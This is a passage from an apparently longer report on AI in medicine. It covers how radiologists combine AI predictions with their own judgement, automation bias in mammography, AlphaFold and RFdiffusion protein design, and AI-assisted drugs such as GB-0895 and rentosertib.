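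When the radiologists saw CheXpert's predictions, they moved their own estimates closer to them, and the average gap shrank by 18.3%. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4.0%. Low effort is unlikely to explain why the predictions did not improve average accuracy, because a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the scans.

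Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure, but reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was there.

### How readers should combine two opinions, and how they do

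Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists give the prediction too little weight, and they treat it as independent of what they have already seen, although it is based on the same X-ray.

An example with invented numbers shows how these mistakes work. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a certain finding, and that a radiologist, working alone, gives 100 of the 1,000 patients a probability of exactly 50%. Half of those 100 do have it. The model's predictions are accurate across all 1,000 patients:

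| Model's prediction | Patients with the finding, among all 1,000 | Patients with the finding, among the 100 the radiologist rated 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 of 120 | 30 of 40 |
| 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 60 |
| 8% | 64 of 780 | No such patients |

Now the model gives 40% for a patient the radiologist rated 50%. The last column shows that 20 of 60 such patients have the finding, so the radiologist should lower the estimate to 33%. A shadow that makes the radiologist suspicious usually raises the model's prediction too, often to 80%, so a prediction of only 40% is mildly reassuring.

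A radiologist who forgets this overlap treats the prediction as fresh evidence. A random patient has the finding with odds of 1 to 4, and a prediction of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, which are 2.67 times as high. The radiologist therefore multiplies their own odds of 1 to 1 by 2.67 and arrives at 73%. That would be correct if the model had used independent evidence, such as a blood test the radiologist had not seen, but here it moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

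Giving the model too little weight means multiplying by a smaller number. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists raise this factor to the power of 0.26, when full weight would be a power of 1. The factor 2.67 then becomes 1.29, and the estimate rises to 56%. The same calculations for a prediction of 80% give the other row of this table:

| Model's prediction | Correct estimate | Ignoring the overlap | Ignoring the overlap and giving the model too little weight |
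|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 94% | 67% |
| 40% | 33% | 73% | 56% |

If the model predicts 80%, the radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough. If it predicts 40%, giving the prediction too little weight makes the error smaller, but the radiologist would still have done better without the model. The real radiologists behaved similarly. For CheXpert predictions between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average when they should have lowered them.

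Underweighting alone could not have caused this harm, because a radiologist who adjusts too little still moves towards the right answer. The researchers therefore concluded that radiologists also ignore the overlap, and a model of behaviour with both mistakes fitted the data better than the alternatives they tested. They also considered whether radiologists, perhaps fearing lawsuits, report the higher of the two probabilities, but that would not explain why radiologists lowered their estimates when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent.

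In about a quarter of readings, the theory predicted that AI would help even a radiologist who ignored the overlap, and there the average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose by 0.042 in the 22.5% of readings where ignoring the overlap would push the radiologist the wrong way, and by 0.032 in the rest. Weighted by how common each group is, these changes add up to almost nothing. By the same calculation, combining the opinions perfectly would have cut the error by about 0.077, roughly a third of the average error of 0.22.

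The experiment has limits. The radiologists had seen only fifty examples of CheXpert's output before they began, and might have learned to use it better with more practice. The researchers registered the main comparison in advance, but not their analysis of the two mistakes.

### Which radiologists benefit

If AI helps some radiologists and harms others, a hospital might give it only to those it helps. About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment improved with AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues used data on 140 of the participants and 15 findings to look for ways to identify those who improved.

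On an error scale from 0 to 100, radiologists working alone averaged between about 6 and 14. AI's effect ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. After a correction for chance variation, the half of radiologists who benefited more improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and skill did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. A radiologist who happens to misjudge a patient without AI will probably do better on the second attempt, with or without help, so Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on different patients. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain more. The accuracy of the AI's predictions did matter, as radiologists did worse when the predictions were further from the experts' opinion.

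In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) qualifies the result on skill by adding a second trait, calibration, which is how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than equally well-calibrated peers, or better calibrated than equally accurate peers. These associations were found in the full sample of 227 radiologists, but neither was significant in a subsample of 140, so hospitals should not yet use them to decide who gets AI. The average gain was also small. Across 15 findings, many of them rare, accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

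### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, seems to be the opposite of giving AI too little weight. The best-known experiment on it in breast imaging is from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

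| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated. It was also wrong far more often than a good product would be. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with how radiologists performed without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been difficult.

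The two experiments are compatible. Radiologists in the chest X-ray study saw probabilities from a tool they knew to be fallible. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a single answer for each case, and the first ten answers were correct, so the radiologists had good reason to trust the tool. The X-ray study's estimate that radiologists underweight the AI is also an average, and some gave it much more weight than others.

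In a 2026 experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested how a commercial AI tool affected ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged mammograms without AI, then with the tool six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on 14 cases in which the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the tool.

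False alarms from the tool did not have the same effect. On healthy women whom the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, possibly because the tool scored each mark and low scores reassured them. In one example, the tool scored its three marks at 35% or less, and the number of readers who wrongly flagged the woman fell from six out of ten to two. The researchers suggest that companies concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. The test set contained only 60 cases, most chosen to be difficult, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is unknown.

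Experience may matter more for some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 7 out of 30 scans as clearly normal instead of 19, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

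Radiologists can also read a scan correctly and still follow bad AI advice about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, participants who had put a breast image in the correct category changed the patient's care to match a wrong AI risk estimate in 19.4% of cases.

### Evidence that assistance can work

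Other recent studies are more encouraging but mixed. In a 2025 experiment, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a newer version of the software used in the Swedish trial. Hall (2025) reports that with AI their AUC was 4% higher and they spent more time looking at the site of the tumour, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 review of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement when either junior or senior radiologists used AI.

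Most of these experiments lasted only a few sessions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans rose by 16%, but radiologists did not become slower and patients' death rate did not change.

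Radiologists evidently change how they use AI over time, which no short experiment can capture. They may be rejecting the model's output less often because they have learned when it is right, or because they have stopped checking it. Researchers cannot tell which from the rejection rate without an independent diagnosis for each scan.

### Delaying or explaining the AI's opinion

In 2026, a team led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested whether AI misleads radiologists less often if they form their own opinion before seeing its suggestion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six radiologists judged 200 mammograms while the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. Delay alone made almost no difference. Radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and in 33.9%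 when they saw it after making their own judgement.

The two rates fell more, to 17.8% and 17.2%, when the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so familiarity with the images may account for some of the improvement. According to AuntMinnieEurope, half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong unusually often.

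Another approach is to tell radiologists how certain the AI is. Dratsch recommended showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). This is probably not enough on its own, because CheXpert gave probabilities and its uncertain predictions still made radiologists less accurate.

At RSNA's conference in late 2026, Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented a system that gives more direct instructions. The system shows radiologists when a positive prediction is reliable, when a negative one is reliable, and when to ignore the AI. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with ordinary AI, and 61.7% without AI.

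The gain is impressive, but specificity and AUC did not differ significantly from unaided reading. The test also differed greatly from real screening, because about a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, whereas in screening almost none do. Bahl wants larger studies in more varied populations.

As long as radiologists receive the AI's opinion as advice, their assessments reflect only part of any improvement in the model. In the worked example, if a better model predicted 95% instead of 80%, a radiologist who made the same two mistakes would move from 67% to only 76%. Better models would still help, because they would make fewer errors and give fewer of the uncertain predictions that do the most harm. But if radiologists can learn to use AI properly with the help of heatmaps or reliability warnings, hospitals could benefit more from the models they already have.

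### Dividing the cases

The other remedy is to stop combining the two opinions. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes between using AI as one of the two readers, to sort scans by risk, and to advise the radiologist. The Swedish trial combined sorting with advice. Sorting can also influence radiologists, because a list of high-risk scans contains more cancers than usual. Radiologists reading it may start to recall women more or less readily without noticing.

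Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the cases in their experiment. A computer uses CheXpert's prediction to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. The choice depends on the cost of a radiologist's time, which they put at $10 per patient, and the cost of missing a finding. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding is very costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction.

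The reason is that CheXpert alone is more accurate than a radiologist using CheXpert when the model is confident that a finding is absent, while radiologists do better than the model when it is uncertain. Dividing the cases to minimise errors would produce more accurate diagnoses than radiologists working alone and save $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time. If radiologists combined their own judgment with the AI's predictions perfectly, it would make sense to show them the predictions in many more cases.

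This division is a calculation from past X-rays that considers one finding at a time, and the experiment did not test it on patients. If AI reads some scans alone, no radiologist can catch its mistakes on them. US regulators have mostly approved tools that support a doctor, and a hospital would have to decide who is responsible when the software misses something.

The quality of the model matters more when cases are divided between AI and radiologists. When AI decides a case alone, the patient gets the full benefit of any improvement in its accuracy, and a model that is confident and correct more often can take over more cases. A model that could also use the clinical history might take over some cases that now need a radiologist. But the calculated gains come from CheXpert, a specialised model from 2019, and a pause on new models would not prevent hospitals from testing such a division with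 the software they already have.

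## AlphaFold and the design of new proteins

Drug designers use AI years before any patient takes the drug they are working on. A designer who knows the shape of a target protein can look for a molecule that fits it. AlphaFold, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, predicts these shapes and earned its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024. Other specialised models generate designs for proteins that do not occur in nature. Biologists call this de novo protein design.

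### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's amino acid sequence from DNA. Finding its shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Fifty years of these experiments produced about 130,000 distinct structures, which cover less than 0.1% of the proteins with a known sequence.

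A computer cannot try every shape. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, so a search that tried 10¹³ a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which relies on evidence from evolution instead. The software takes a protein's sequence and searches databases, one of which covers more than two billion sequences, for related proteins in other organisms. It then lines up the related proteins in a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain.

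The table is useful because related proteins usually keep the same shape even after many of their amino acids have changed. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge and touches position 47, which has a negative charge, so the two attract each other. A mutation that made position 12 negative would push them apart and might ruin the protein, unless position 47 also became positive. Now suppose each position is positive in half of 1,000 related proteins and negative in the other half. If the positions changed independently, about 500 proteins would have opposite charges at the two positions. If 950 do, the positions are probably close together in the folded protein. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that the first AlphaFold, from 2018, used such correlated mutations.

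AlphaFold 2 keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions, or 90,000 entries for a chain of 300 amino acids. Each entry holds the network's current information about how the two positions relate in space. Each of the network's 48 successive blocks updates both tables using the information in both. The blocks also combine the entries linking any three positions, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If position 12 is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from position 47, and position 47 is 5 Å from position 80, then positions 12 and 80 cannot be more than 10 Å apart.

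The last part of the network turns these tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them in several rounds. Neighbouring pieces can separate, which allows the network to correct one part of the protein without disturbing the rest. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input. Jumper and colleagues examined the intermediate shapes and found that some proteins reached their final form within the first few blocks, while a coronavirus protein called ORF8 kept rearranging almost until the end.

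AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the predicted distances to nearby atoms match the real ones. Across 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, a chain's average score had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured accuracy of its predicted structure. A chemist can use the scores to decide which parts of a prediction to trust.

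DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where biologists deposit their experimental results. It then had an early version predict about 350,000 more structures and trained the final version on both real structures and confident predictions. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. This fits Emilia Javorsky's account of medical progress, in which scientists build models for specific problems from carefully curated data.

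In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best entry. DeepMind released the software and the first 365,000 predictions in July 2021. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had previously covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. A year after the release, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, though it left out viral ones for safety reasons.

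AlphaFold 2 does much worse when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, or when a protein gets its shape mainly from contact with different proteins. It can also give high confidence scores to wrong predictions. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids with very high confidence scores were in the wrong place.

### AlphaFold 3, and what a structure leaves out

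Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, introduced a version of AlphaFold that models proteins together with other molecules. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* lists these as small molecules, ions, DNA, RNA and chemically modified amino acids. Most drugs are small molecules, and drug designers want to see how they sit in a protein's pocket. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 3 predicts this more accurately than traditional docking software and improves on its predecessor for antibodies bound to their targets.

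Even a perfect picture of a drug in its pocket does not show how tightly the drug binds. Chemists measure tightness by the dissociation constant, the concentration at which a molecule occupies half of its target. At concentration C, a molecule with constant K occupies a share C ÷ (C + K) of the target. If C is 10 nanomolar, a molecule with a constant of 1 nanomolar occupies 91% of the target, and one with a constant of 1,000 nanomolar occupies 1%. Two molecules can differ this much even when they sit in similar positions in the same pocket, so chemists must measure binding strength or calculate it separately.

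Proteins also change shape. AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug may need to bind to a shape the protein takes only when another molecule is present.

The structure of a target also does not show whether a drug will be toxic, because toxicity depends on what else the drug binds to, how the liver breaks it down and how much of it reaches each organ.

Learning whether the target matters in the disease is often the hardest part. Hill and Stein give the example of HIV protease, an enzyme that the virus needs to reproduce. Researchers disabled the enzyme and found that the resulting virus particles could not infect cells, which made the enzyme a good target. Others solved its structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit its binding site, and the FDA approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 1995. The structure helped chemists design the drug, but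 they already knew from the earlier experiments which protein to block.

### Designing a protein that does not exist

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. A protein designer does the reverse, looking for a sequence that will fold into a useful shape, such as one that sticks to a virus. Designers call a protein that sticks to a chosen target a binder.

RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, is a diffusion model, the kind of AI also used to generate pictures from text. Watson, Juergens and colleagues describe how they built it in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023). They scrambled real protein structures in up to 200 small steps, shifting and turning the amino acids at random, and trained a network to undo the scrambling. For this network they adapted RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor similar to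 AlphaFold, which worked far better than training a new one from scratch for the same length of time.

Designing a binder takes four steps:

1. The designer gives RFdiffusion the target's structure and marks a few "hotspot" amino acids where the new protein should attach. The model starts with randomly placed pieces and removes the noise step by step until they form a backbone, the chain without its side groups, that sits against the target.
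2. A second network, ProteinMPNN, proposes sequences that should fold into this backbone, typically eight for each one.
3. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of each sequence, and the designer discards those for which the prediction is uncertain or differs from the intended shape.
4. The laboratory makes the remaining proteins, usually in bacteria, and measures whether they bind.

Each run starts from different noise, so the designer can generate thousands of candidates. AlphaFold is a useful filter in the third step because it did not produce the design, although it learned from much the same data as RFdiffusion and could make some of the same mistakes.

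### How many designs it takes to find a binder

Watson and colleagues designed proteins to bind five targets, including a protein on the surface of the influenza virus, the insulin receptor and PD-L1, a target of cancer drugs. They tested 95 designs for each target, 475 in all. They counted a design as a success if its signal was at least half as strong as that of a protein already known to bind. About 90 designs (19%) succeeded, including at least one for every target.

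Their laboratory's earlier method used Rosetta, software that scores designs with formulas based on physics. It had a success rate roughly 100 times lower on the same targets. Watson and colleagues attribute a factor of ten to RFdiffusion and another ten to filtering with AlphaFold. If a share p of designs bind, finding one takes 1 ÷ p tests on average, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) tests:

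| Method | Share that bind | Tests per binder, on average | Tests for a 95% chance of a binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta | About 0.19% | About 530 | About 1,600 |
| Rosetta, filtered with AlphaFold | About 1.9% | About 53 | About 160 |
| RFdiffusion, filtered with AlphaFold | 19% | About 5 | 15 |

The first two rates in the table follow from the rough factors of ten. The calculation treats every target as equally difficult, but Watson and colleagues estimate that Rosetta with AlphaFold filtering would have succeeded with 5.5% of designs for the insulin receptor and none for the influenza protein. *Identifying well-folded de novo proteins in the new era* also gives a wide range for strong binders in older studies, from 0.01% to 2.5%.

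A laboratory can test 15 or even 95 proteins much more easily than thousands. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* describes researchers using the older method to compute about two million designs for each target and test about 20,000. Newer projects still generate many candidates on the computer. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* reports 20,000 to 30,000 backbones for a protein found on the cells of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. But a computer can produce them quickly, since RFdiffusion needs as little as 11 seconds for a protein of 100 amino acids.

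Most of the successes were only starting points, because the researchers tested them at 10 micromolar, a concentration high enough for even weak binders to give a signal. The best influenza binder had a dissociation constant of 28 nanomolar, and its measured structure matched the design to within 0.63 Å. The researchers also built new proteins around a short piece of p53, a protein that protects against cancer, to make the piece bind more tightly to its natural partner, MDM2. The dissociation constant fell from 600 nanomolar to 0.5, which at a concentration of 10 nanomolar raises the occupied share of MDM2 from under 2% to about 95%.

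Harder designs fail more often. Of 608 designs meant to assemble into symmetrical clusters, at least 87 formed clusters of the right size. The researchers confirmed only one of 48 designs for a hollow, nearly spherical particle. They also did not determine whether the binders stick to other proteins in the body, which could cause side effects.

### A designed vaccine that few people used

A hollow particle of this kind is the basis of SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022. *Our Response to COVID-19*, from the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, calls it the world's first medicine developed with computational protein design.

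The immune system reacts strongly to repeated patterns, which are common on the surface of viruses. In 2016, Neil King's group at the institute began designing proteins that assemble themselves into small spheres on which they could display pieces of a virus. When the pandemic began, King's group and David Veesler's group made a vaccine by attaching to such a sphere 60 copies of the receptor-binding domain, the part of the coronavirus that grips human cells. *Recombinant Protein Vaccines against Human Betacoronaviruses* explains that researchers designed the sphere on a computer but took the receptor-binding domain from the virus. The vaccine also contains GlaxoSmithKline's adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

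SK bioscience, a South Korean company, compared SKYCovione with AstraZeneca's vaccine in a phase 3 trial of 4,037 adults. UW Medicine reports that SKYCovione produced about three times as many neutralising antibodies, which stop the virus from infecting cells. Antibody levels rose at least fourfold in 98% of people given SKYCovione and 87% of those given AstraZeneca's vaccine. These results measure immune responses and do not directly show how many people each vaccine would keep from falling ill, although the university's announcement calls SKYCovione "more effective".

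By then most people who wanted a vaccine had already had one, and newer vaccines aimed at the Omicron variant were available. The Korea Times (2022) reported that South Korea bought 610,000 of the 10 million doses it had planned for. Only about 3,700 people had received a dose by late November 2022, according to Kim (2022), in *SK Bio "hasn't manufactured SKYCovione after first batch"*. The company stopped regular production that month. The World Health Organization listed the vaccine for emergency use in June 2023, but that September the company withdrew its application in the European Union, for commercial reasons according to the European Medicines Agency.

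Researchers designed this particle with Rosetta (Precision Vaccinations, 2023), not with the kind of AI behind AlphaFold. *Protein engineering*, a review of the field, describes Rosetta's scoring as physics-based. The vaccine shows that a protein designed on a computer can pass a large human trial. It also shows that a good design can arrive too late, since testing, approval and competition still determine how many people benefit.

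### An antibody engineered with AI

Antibodies are proteins that bind tightly to one target, and companies already sell many of them as drugs. GB-0895, an antibody from the American company Generate:Biomedicines, blocks TSLP, a protein that drives inflammation in asthma. In December 2025, Generate:Biomedicines (2025) announced two phase 3 trials in about 1,600 people with severe asthma that other medicines do not control.

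In one of them, SOLAIRIA-1, participants receive the antibody or a placebo every six months over a year, according to CenterWatch's *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 Adjunctive Therapy in Adults and Adolescents*. Both trials were recruiting in April 2026. ClinicalTrialsFind's *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 Adjunctive Therapy in Adults and Adolescents* lists 786 planned participants for SOLAIRIA-1 and expects the main data to be complete in November 2028. It lists the same planned size for the other trial, SOLAIRIA-2, and expects that trial's main data one month later. Nobody will therefore know for about two years whether the antibody works better than a placebo. If the review then takes the average 1.3 years, approval would come in 2030 at the earliest.

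Generate:Biomedicines moved its antibody straight from phase 1 to phase 3. The trials' website, *Are you living with severe asthma?*, gives three reasons: TSLP is a well-validated target, the antibody's effect lasted in phase 1, and its safety results were favourable. Skipping phase 2, which takes 3.6 years on average, saves a lot of time, but much of that saving comes from earlier research on TSLP that did not depend on the company's AI.

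The company describes the antibody itself as "engineered with AI", which could mean anything from a few changes to an existing antibody to an entirely new one. The engineering may explain why the effect lasts long enough for two doses a year. But the trials compare GB-0895 with a placebo, so even a success would not show that AI produced a better antibody than older methods would have. According to Renaissance Capital, the company counts three computationally engineered proteins that have reached human trials, and GB-0895 is the most advanced.

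### What biologists did with the predictions

Few drugs could have gone from an AlphaFold prediction to approval since 2021, so economists have looked for earlier effects.

AlphaFold gave biologists much more new information about some proteins than about others, and Hill and Stein used this difference to study its effect on research. Of the 546,646 well-documented proteins they studied, about 8% already had an experimental structure in 2021, so a prediction added little. The rest had none. If AlphaFold affected research, work on the proteins without a structure should have grown faster after 2021. For example, if papers on proteins with a structure fell from 1,000 a year to 900 while papers on the others rose from 500 to 540, the growth factors would be 0.90 and 1.08. The relative increase would be 20%, since 1.08 ÷ 0.90 = 1.20.

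The actual relative increase was 16–25%, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that cover several proteins, and it reached 35–40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold. Papers on proteins without an earlier structure were also about 50% more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers, which makes it less likely that something unrelated caused the increase. But the increase started from a low base, because proteins with a structure had previously attracted at least nine times as many papers each.

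AlphaFold contributed to a new discovery about how sperm and egg cells fuse. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. An AlphaFold prediction led her team to suspect that a little-known protein, Tmem81, forms a complex with two other sperm proteins, and their experiments supported the idea.

AlphaFold has not replaced experiments on protein structure. Biologists deposited new structures at about the same rate as before, and increasingly used AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret their X-ray data. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026), which analyzed 245,396 experimental structures, also found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 appeared.

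### Why drug research has changed less

Hill and Stein made the same comparison for an early step in drug discovery, laboratory tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no significant increase in these tests for proteins whose first structure came from AlphaFold.

The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. The data end in 2024 and come mostly from published research, but drug companies keep many of their tests secret. The data also cover only small molecules, so they would miss new protein drugs made with tools like RFdiffusion. AlphaFold may also have helped chemists improve drugs for familiar targets, which this comparison was not designed to detect.

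The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) gives a more favourable assessment, based on five million publications, patents and other records. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights its findings that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures, and that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold as typical work in structural biology. DeepMind commissioned the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab describes its assessment as independent. The results are associations, and some of the difference may reflect who used the tool, since Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. The study also found only a "moderate and mixed impact" on patents, clinical articles and research related to disease.

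The effect on drugs may have been limited because biologists know too little about the role of many potential drug targets. A company has little reason to search for a molecule that blocks a protein unless someone has shown that blocking it might help patients. Hill and Stein think this explanation is more likely than the alternative, that biologists had already solved the structures of most useful targets. They cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target about 15%, leaving roughly 3,800.

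If they are right, even perfect structure prediction would not remove the main obstacle, and more experiments in cells and animals would speed up drug development more. A pause on training frontier models would not stop those experiments or take away AlphaFold or RFdiffusion. It could still delay cures if frontier models would make the experiments faster or help biologists choose better ones. AlphaFold's record cannot show whether frontier models would do this, because AlphaFold does neither by itself.

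Biologists may already be producing the missing knowledge. By 2024, papers on how proteins relate to disease had shifted strongly towards proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold. Hill and Stein expect that drug research could follow once biologists understand these proteins better, though they call this speculative.

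## Rentosertib, a drug whose target and molecule were both found with AI

AlphaFold can show drug designers a protein's shape, but they still have to choose which protein to target. Insilico Medicine, founded in 2014, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, an oral drug for a deadly lung disease. When the first patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial took a dose in September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial as the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. The antibody GB-0895 was already in phase 3 by then, but its developer started with a well-established target.

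Most of the public information about rentosertib comes from Insilico or from the doctors who ran its trials. The main results appeared in scientific journals. The company's filing for its Hong Kong stock listing also gives figures that are less flattering than those in its press releases.

### A disease that scars the lungs

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. The lungs stiffen, breathing becomes harder, and the damage is permanent. PUMCH, the hospital of the trial's lead investigator, estimates in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) that 5 million people have the disease and that they survive three to four years on average after diagnosis.

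*Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) lists three drugs approved for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF): pirfenidone, nintedanib and nerandomilast. The FDA approved nerandomilast in October 2025. Pirfenidone and nintedanib slow the decline in lung function but do not reverse it. Several other candidates have failed in late-stage trials.

Doctors track the disease by measuring forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can force out after the deepest possible breath. FVC falls as scarring spreads. The reading also depends partly on how hard the patient blows, so it can change between visits even if the lungs have not changed.

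### How the software chose the target

According to a July release from Insilico Medicine (2026), the company's target-finding software, PandaOmics, ranked proteins by combining molecular data from scarred tissue, maps of how proteins influence one another, estimates of which changes cause disease, and information from papers and patents. It also scored proteins on their links to ageing, because IPF mostly affects older people.

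TNIK was the top-ranked candidate in a search among kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group to them. It takes part in several signalling pathways that drive scarring and inflammation.

TNIK's high rank only suggested that it was a good target, so the company tested it in the laboratory. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) presents the case for TNIK as a target against scarring. A separate mouse study, *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway*, found that a different TNIK blocker reduced lung scarring caused by radiation. This supports the choice of target, although radiation damage in mice is a different disease from IPF.

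*AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the project, acknowledges that cancer researchers had long studied the protein TNIK. The software's contribution was to connect it to IPF, partly by drawing on other scientists' published work.

### How the software designed the molecule

A kinase takes the phosphate it needs from a molecule called ATP, which sits in a pocket of the enzyme. A drug can block the kinase by occupying that pocket. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the AI generated molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with a particular amino acid in the "hinge", a strip along the edge of TNIK's pocket. The design also included a water-repelling group that fills the deep part of the pocket.

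Human cells contain hundreds of other kinases with similar pockets that the drug should not bind. Insilico's design software, Chemistry42, includes tools that estimate which other kinases a molecule would bind, how tightly it would bind its target, how the body would absorb and break it down, and how chemists could make it.

The company's chemists still had to make and test the promising candidates. They also used an experimental structure of TNIK with a molecule bound to it. *AI Meets IPF* therefore overstates the software's role with the phrase "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence".

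RTTNews reports that Insilico made only 78 molecules and took 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate, the molecule a company selects for the safety studies that precede human trials. Insilico says early discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years.

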